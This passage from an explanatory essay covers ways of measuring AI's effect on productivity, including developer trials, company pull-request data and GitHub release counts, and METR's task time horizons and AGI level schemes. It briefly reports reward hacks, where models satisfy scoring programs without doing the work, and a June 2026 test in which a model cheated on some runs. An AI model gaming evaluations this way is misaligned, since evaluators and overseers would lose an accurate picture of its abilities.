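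| Share of the old working time that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

If AI speeds up only 27 percent of a job, making that part instant instead of ten times as fast barely increases total output. If it speeds up 95 percent, the same improvement nearly triples output. A better coding model can therefore be worth little to an engineer who spends most of the day in meetings, but a great deal to one who has already automated nearly everything else.

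The share *p* has to come from the hours people worked before they had AI. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) examines how the answer changes when the share comes from the hours they work with AI. In an example from a METR post (2026), a researcher spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 hours of coding and 4 of meetings, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in 8, a factor of 2.5. Coding would have filled 16 of the 20 hours, so *p* is 0.8. Using 0.5, the share of the day spent coding with AI, gives 1.6 instead of 2.5.

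The post is mainly about a low-effort way to estimate time savings from records of real work. Its author took 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful task. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave factors between about 1.5 and 13. The author regards these factors as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, because they leave out tasks people did without AI and include tasks people would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them, which accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated hours, would not have existed without AI.

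### When people shift their time

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. But when a task takes less time, people tend to do more of it, much as they fly more when fares fall. If a flight drops from $1,000 to $100 and someone goes from one trip a year to five, she gains at least $900, the saving on the trip she would have taken anyway. Her gain is less than $4,500, the saving on all five, because she didn't think the other four were worth $1,000 each.

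The same reasoning applies to hours. A researcher who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else gets a tool that makes coding four times as fast. Last year's typical week of work now takes 25 hours, so her uplift on her old tasks is 1.6. Suppose she still works 40 hours and still splits them evenly. She produces four times as much code and the same amount of everything else, and this new week's work would have taken 100 hours by hand, which makes the uplift on her new tasks 2.5. The 1.6 leaves out what she gains by moving time to the work that AI has made cheap. The 2.5 prices all the extra code at hours she would never have spent on it. Her gain in value lies between them, and METR (2026) gives this as a general rule, which it takes from the economics of price indices:

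uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where the uplift on new tasks greatly exceeds the uplift in value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, lists some from his own office, such as diagramming every dependency in a project or redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

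Kwa asked what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor implied about its researchers' output. He started from a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is code raised to the power β times other work raised to the power 1 − β, with β the share of time that went to coding before AI. If other work stays the same and code rises by a factor *M*, output rises by a factor of *M* to the power β. With β at one half, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times, when code rises eightfold. For the researcher with four times the code, the formula gives 2, which is between 1.6 and 2.5, as it should be. The formula has diminishing returns, since each doubling of code multiplies output by only 1.41 when β is one half.

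The formula also assumes a particular degree to which extra code can substitute for other work. Kwa varied this assumption, and the answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91 over the range he considered reasonable. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. Strictly fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, are impossible on these numbers, because someone who spent half the week coding could at most double their other work, even if coding became instant, and so would have no use for more than twice the code.

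The eightfold rise is the weak point in Kwa's estimate of 2.83, which treats a line of code from 2026 as equivalent to one from 2024. In METR's first trial with developers, the ten who could be compared wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, output per contributor has risen 4.4 times. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, that puts the uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code the project doesn't need because they enjoy coding with AI. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, and he notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree. For the team with 4,000 lines a week, his basic formula gives 2 if coding was half the job and 1.5 if it was 30 percent, both higher than the 1.3 in the example. Allowing for diminishing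 returns doesn't fully account for how little some of the extra code may be worth.

### Trials with and without AI

Experimenters can avoid much of this modelling by comparing people's results on tasks with and without AI. In the GPT-3 experiment that produced the ratio of 1.27, 100 programmers wrote code for sample web pages. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but its definition of the ratio still matters. Its designers divided the performance of people and computers working together by that of whichever did better alone.

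The choice of baseline can reverse a result. The study's supplement, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, lists 79 earlier measurements from 25 papers. In one of them, people diagnosed skin conditions correctly 46 percent of the time, the computer 66 percent, and people with the computer's help 58 percent. The combination was a quarter more accurate than people alone but about an eighth less accurate than the computer alone. Across all 79 measurements, the ratio of the combination's performance to that of the better of the two alone averaged 0.96, so the combination usually did no better. Researchers in the field had expected an average of about 1.2.

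The early trials of coding tools used short, self-contained jobs. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool, in which programmers had to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. They didn't have to fit their work into existing code or meet colleagues' standards.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on the kind of work such trials leave out. The researchers, working for METR, recruited 16 developers, who brought 246 real tasks from mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. The developers used tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.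 They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI, which is an uplift of 0.84.

The result is imprecise because the study had only 16 participants, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer. It also covers only experts working on code they knew well. The finding about self-reports is more troubling for productivity surveys, because people who had just done the work and were recording their time still got the direction of the effect wrong.

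METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones took 4 percent less, which correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the trial, for which METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer has one task like that and one 10-hour task on which AI makes no difference. If he submits only the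 10-hour task, the measured uplift is 1. Across both tasks, AI lets him do 30 hours of work in 12, an uplift of 2.5.

This selection almost certainly lowers the estimate, and METR considers the figures a likely lower bound. The reversal from slower to somewhat faster is believable, especially since the developers METR interviewed gave the same impression. The size of the gain is unknown. Developers who run several AI agents at once also do other work while they wait, so they can't easily say how long any one task took.

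### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a whole company changed how it works, which a trial of single tasks can't show. The company is a mid-sized business software firm with no limits on AI spending. In June 2025 its technology chief set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

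By April 2026 the company had reached its goal. Among the 564 developers with enough months of data, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. The company was then labelling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored, so the machine-to-human ratio was about 9, although output, counted in pull requests, had only doubled. If those labels are right, AI wrote about 40 of an average developer's 44 monthly pull requests, and the developer wrote the other 4. Developers used to write 21 by hand, so about 17 of the AI's 40 replaced human work and 23 were additional.

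The 2.09 figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave average increases of only 14 to 18 percent since adoption, one of them not statistically significant. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and productive people may use more AI, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

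The gain also built up slowly. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. A trial that lasts a few weeks would miss most of this. The gain was 12 percent and not significant in repositories created before 2022, compared with 44 percent in newer ones. That helps explain why METR's experts, working on mature projects, got so little from their tools.

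The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer grew faster than pull requests overall. These results don't fit well with developers splitting one change into two, the simplest way to game a public target. Bug fixes grew fastest, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the AI's code.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

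Uplift for a team can be much lower than for the person writing the code, because the team also spends time on review. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and a colleague two hours to review, and AI halves the writing time. The author's uplift is 2, but the team's time per change falls from eight hours to five, an uplift of 1.6. If the changes get bigger and review takes three hours, the team's uplift is 1.33. If the team skips human review, a change takes only the three hours of writing and the uplift rises to about 2.7, but part of that gain comes from less checking.

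So far the company's figures show no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would detect code that breaks within days, but they would miss code that works and that nobody understands two years later.

The company's bills give a rough idea of what additional AI spending buys. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while monthly pull requests per developer rose by 18, to about 1.7 times the July level. If the extra spending caused the whole rise, each additional pull request cost about $45. At an assumed $15,000 a month, a programmer who produces 26 pull requests a month, the July level, costs about $575 per pull request. Even if the additional AI pull requests were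 worth only a tenth as much as the programmer's, AI would still be slightly cheaper for the same value.

This changes if a colleague on the same salary spends an hour reviewing each pull request. Each of the AI's pull requests then costs about $140, most of it for the reviewer's time, and each of the programmer's costs about $670. If the AI's are worth a tenth as much as the programmer's, the company pays about $1,400 for the equivalent of one ordinary pull request and would do better to hire.

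### From code to software that people use

Merged code is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI from lines of code to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI are using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

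| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same developers are 17 times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on what we measure. Both "coding activity up 180 percent", which refers to commits, and "releases up 30 percent" correctly describe the result.

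Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much of a gain carries over to the next stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and above 1, a large supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The estimates fit an elasticity of 0.25, so abundant code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to review and assemble it.

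Suppose human effort is fixed at a stage where 1 percent more code would raise output by half a percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent. This gain shrinks again at the next stage. A tool that helps a little with releases can therefore raise final output more than one that helps enormously with writing code. The calculation leaves out that real developers can move the hours they save to later stages.

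Kwa's analysis of Anthropic seems to contradict this, since he considered elasticities below 0.5 implausible there. At 0.3, coding would have to be more than 100 times as fast as before and take up only 3.5 percent of researchers' time. But the two estimates concern different work. A researcher can run a rough script as soon as it is written, whereas software for other people has to be reviewed, assembled and released. The GitHub figures also show that a formula based on lines can greatly overestimate output. With coding at half the job, Kwa's basic formula would turn 17.3 times the lines into about 4.2 times the output, but releases rose by less than a third. Part of that difference may arise because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with two.

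Even released software is worth little if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge. They report that the number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total usage has not. A growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't yet show which explanation is right. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the team that asks for a program is often the one that runs it.

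## The length of tasks AI can complete

Counts of code, pull requests and releases measure how much AI produces, but not how big a job it can finish without help. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes measuring this by treating AGI as a position on a scale from seconds to years. A system is a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert, but not the system, is limited to time *t*. A one-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing an operating system. A one-year AGI would beat them at nearly everything, because people can usually split longer projects into parts.

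Ngo chose time because people find it hard to keep a long piece of work coherent, and language models drift further from their training data as a task goes on. A reader objected that equally long tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, and the reader expected AI to manage it soon. Working out how to design a new kind of laser sensor might also take a month, but the designer has to develop concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, though he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise guess.

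The definition is hard to test directly. Testing performance on "most cognitive tasks" requires a list of tasks and a way to weight them, a problem the Turing Ratio did not solve. Assigning five experts to each of 100 one-month tasks would also require 500 months of work, which would cost $7.5 million at $15,000 a month. Someone would then have to judge which startup or operating system was better. In a test for one-year AGI, newer models would probably replace the one being tested before the experts finished.

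### METR's procedure

METR kept expressing ability in human time but no longer tried to cover most cognitive tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Length seemed sensible to measure because agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

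The researchers start with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025, so they combined three. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), one set has 66 single steps that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds, while another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The researchers compare all the tasks on one scale, the time they take a person.

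METR then pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

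The AI agent makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success, *p*, from the logarithm of the task's length, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. The slope β determines how steeply the success rate falls with each doubling of task length.

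A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can differ widely. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and varied from one attempt to the next on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

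### Choosing a success rate

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The log-odds of success therefore fall by β = 1.386/3.42, or about 0.4, each time task length doubles. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50 percent horizon, so its log-odds are about −0.3, which gives a success rate of 43 percent.

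This model's time horizon is nearly five hours or under half an hour, depending on the success rate required. The same curve gives about 7 minutes at 90 percent and 7 seconds at 99 percent, although the last figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Requiring a higher success rate can change which model looks better. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These imply a steeper slope, about 0.56. The table gives the success rates from the two curves.

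| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 20 minutes | 83% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 22% |

Between August and November 2025, the best 50 percent horizon doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose by only two minutes. On tasks shorter than 20 minutes, the curves put GPT-5 slightly ahead of the November model, though the difference is too small to trust. A similar divergence in METR's later figures puzzled readers of the post *METR Time Horizons*, because the two horizons had previously moved together. One suggested explanation was that measurement noise had inflated the newest 50 percent figures.

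*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord 2025) looks for a simple rule to explain the gap between the two horizons. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon should then be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's 80 percent figure. The model failed short tasks more often than this rule predicts and long tasks less often, so something besides length made some tasks hard. Ord also points out that AI can fail at simple spatial reasoning, which takes a person very little time.

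The best success rate to use depends on how long results take to check and how much harm a failure does. Someone who gives Opus 4.5 a hundred eight-hour tasks can expect it to complete 43, which saves 344 hours of work. If each result takes an hour to check, the net saving is 244 hours. If each takes four, checking takes 400 hours, and the person would have done better without the AI. Repeated attempts help less than one would expect from the average success rate, because the AI fails some tasks every time. Even an 80 percent success rate is far too low for tasks where one mistake can destroy a database.

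### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR 2026). The figures in this table up to Opus 4.5 come from that release. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
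| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | not reliable above 16 hours |

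In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the January figures are slightly too high. Even so, the increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years.

How fast the horizon is doubling depends on where the trend line starts. METR calculated three versions for each suite.

| Models included | Original suite | New suite | Growth per year on the new suite |
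|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend since 2019 is the same on both suites partly because METR reused the old values for the earliest models. The new suite shows faster growth since 2023 because its tasks changed the estimates for the same models, lowering those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raising GPT-5's by 55 percent. Opus 4.5's estimate was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times GPT-5's on the new one.

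These differences in doubling time matter for forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, gave an 80 percent interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when AI would complete software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. It gave a date as early as the start of 2027 if the trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. The task length was 16 hours in March 2026, so reaching a month would take 3.4 more doublings. If each doubling takes 196 days, AI would reach a month in January 2028. It would do so in about June 2027 if each takes 131 days, and in January 2027 if each takes 89 days.

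Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview passed 15 hours soon afterwards.

### The ceiling

Fitting a logistic curve requires tasks on both sides of the horizon. If a model passes almost every task, there is little data to show where its success rate would drop to half. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. That is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than five times the central figure. METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, and "we really mean it", David Rein of METR said, according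 to Lee.

Cheating added to the uncertainty in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes, and because the suite has so few long tasks, the scoring of a handful of runs can determine the result. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

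METR has since relied on other kinds of evidence as well. In September, METR (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It used five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget.

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new capability measurements, with an updated time-horizon plot, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse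 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single number would hide that difference, since a model's time horizon on checkable work can grow by hours without the model getting much better at choosing what to work on.

### Whose hours, and which work

How long a task takes a person depends on who does it and how much they already know. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who have to learn an unfamiliar project. Someone who has worked on the project for years may need far less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a normal day.

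Leaving out failed attempts biases the times in the other direction. Suppose two programmers finish a task in four hours each and a third gives up after eight. METR's method gives four hours, although a typical programmer might need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the timed workers were consistently faster or slower than typical workers by as much as individual workers differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

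The tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses that a program scores all of them, that none involves other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the sample of timed workers is small and biased, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a system that can complete a long, well-specified programming task is useful to anyone who has such tasks. But METR's follow-up work supports his doubts about realism. Agents' success rates dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

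The gap may be larger still inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80 percent horizon at about four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. For AI on OpenAI's own research tasks, it puts the horizon at only 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

### Trend and level

Many of these errors would have little effect on the trend. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons changed much more. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different set of machine-learning tasks, also expects the choice of human baseline to affect the level more than the doubling time. However, its human times are estimates by language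 models.

If METR's horizons are too long by a constant factor of ten for some kind of real work, AI will reach any given level at that work 3.3 doublings later than the trend implies, or about 14 months later at 131 days per doubling. A planner who knew the factor could still use the trend by adjusting for the delay.

Ngo's early guess agrees with METR's measurements on the rate of growth but not on the level. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and, in what he called a very haphazard answer, expected a tenfold increase every 18 months. That is one doubling every 5.4 months, the same as the 165 days METR found for models since 2023 on its original suite. But METR's figure for GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes, about 200 times Ngo's starting point. The match in rates may be luck, but the difference in levels is unsurprising because Ngo's scale covers most cognitive tasks and METR's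 covers mainly software.

The reply fails if the error changes over time. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. A change in the kind of task can also alter the trend, as METR's switch from 165 to 131 days showed. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger workers for the harder tasks. If it did, typical workers would take longer on the long tasks than METR recorded, and horizons have grown faster than its figures show. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

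Even an accurate trend in task length may not show how quickly AI's ability is improving. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. The time a task takes a human is measured in equal units, but they may not match equal gains in ability. For example, the tenfold jump from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks may be easier for an AI than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to five hours.

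Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with a curve that could bend and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's time horizon across most of that range. GPT-4o's time horizon was about six minutes in May 2024 and o1's was 40 minutes in December, so some of the rapid growth in 2024 may have required only a small gain in ability.

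That can't explain the growth since then, because outside this range difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. If the 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview is right, the horizon doubled four times in the next 13 months, or about once every 100 days.

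## Levels and composite scores of general ability

METR's time horizon mostly covers software tasks that a program can score. Other scales are meant to grade ability across many kinds of work, either by sorting systems into levels or by combining scores for separate abilities into one number. Their designers have to decide which abilities to include, how much weight to give each, and which people to compare the machine with.

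### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposed a grid modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The rows rank performance, and the columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Level 0, below the five levels in the table, is for software that isn't AI, such as a calculator.

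| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
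| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system is assigned the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but they were rated level 1, Emerging, because that was their level on most other tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI, and that the AGI described in OpenAI's charter was closer to "Exceptional AGI". People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore have different levels in mind.

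Morris and colleagues didn't include a test with the grid, and they left open which tasks belong in the general column and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since no person is good at everything. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 80 tasks out of 100 would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but an Emerging one if the rule is 90 percent. Astra's benchmark scores can't settle its level, partly because they measure the share of problems it solved, not the share of people who would have done worse.

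A system's percentile also depends on who counts as skilled. Suppose 1,000 people can program, and 100 of them do it for a living. A system that beats 850 of the 900 amateurs and 50 of the professionals has beaten 90 percent of the whole group, so it rates as Expert. Among the professionals alone, it rates only as Competent. The grid applies its own standard inconsistently when it rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert. The reason given is that DALL-E 2's pictures are better than most people could draw, but the standard calls for a comparison with people who can draw well.

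The steps between levels aren't equal, even though the levels are numbered as if they were. If skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and the 99th is 1.04 above that. The best person in a million is another 2.4 higher, so the last step could take more than twice as much improvement as the one before it.

A separate scale grades autonomy from 0 (no AI) to 5 (an agent that works without supervision), with tool, consultant, collaborator and expert in between. It describes how people use a system, whereas Epoch AI's automation levels describe who does a particular task. Better performance makes more autonomy possible, but people still have to choose it, so a highly capable system can remain a consultant that answers only when asked. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to require a system at performance level 4 or 5. They also expected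 people to give an uneven system more autonomy on the tasks it does well, and this has happened with coding agents.

### Degrees of generality

The grid has only two columns, so a chatbot that handles language, arithmetic and simple code shares one with a machine that can do every cognitive task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) responded in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* by dividing generality into five degrees above a null value of G.0.

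| Degree | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None given |
| G.5 | All of them | None given |

This separates a Go program from a driving system, both of which the grid classes as narrow. It distinguishes less well between language models. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both rated G.3, although Claude could operate a computer and carry out much longer sequences of actions. That difference appears on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three other scales, where Claude is one level higher for autonomy, for the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and for "efficacy", its power to affect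 its surroundings.

The border between G.3 and G.4 depends on how we divide human work into domains. A system that masters 6 domains out of 10 has a majority and reaches G.4. If we split each of the other four into five specialities, the system has mastered only 6 out of 26 and drops back to G.3 with its abilities unchanged. Measuring task breadth for the Turing Ratio raised the same problem.

The efficacy scale shows how adding ordered levels can mislead. It combines how much a system can change its environment (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the kind of environment (simulated, reached through people, or physical). Each step up in either factor adds one level, so a system with complete control of a simulated world gets E.3, the same as one with slight influence over physical objects. Few safety inspectors would be as worried about a perfect video game player as about a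 weak robot arm near a worker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and accept that its weightings may need to change.

### Ten areas of cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses this definition to score AI from 0 to 100 percent. The score covers ten areas of ability, each worth 10 percent. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results rise and fall together across people.

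| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday facts, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From missing letters to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning something new and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
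| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
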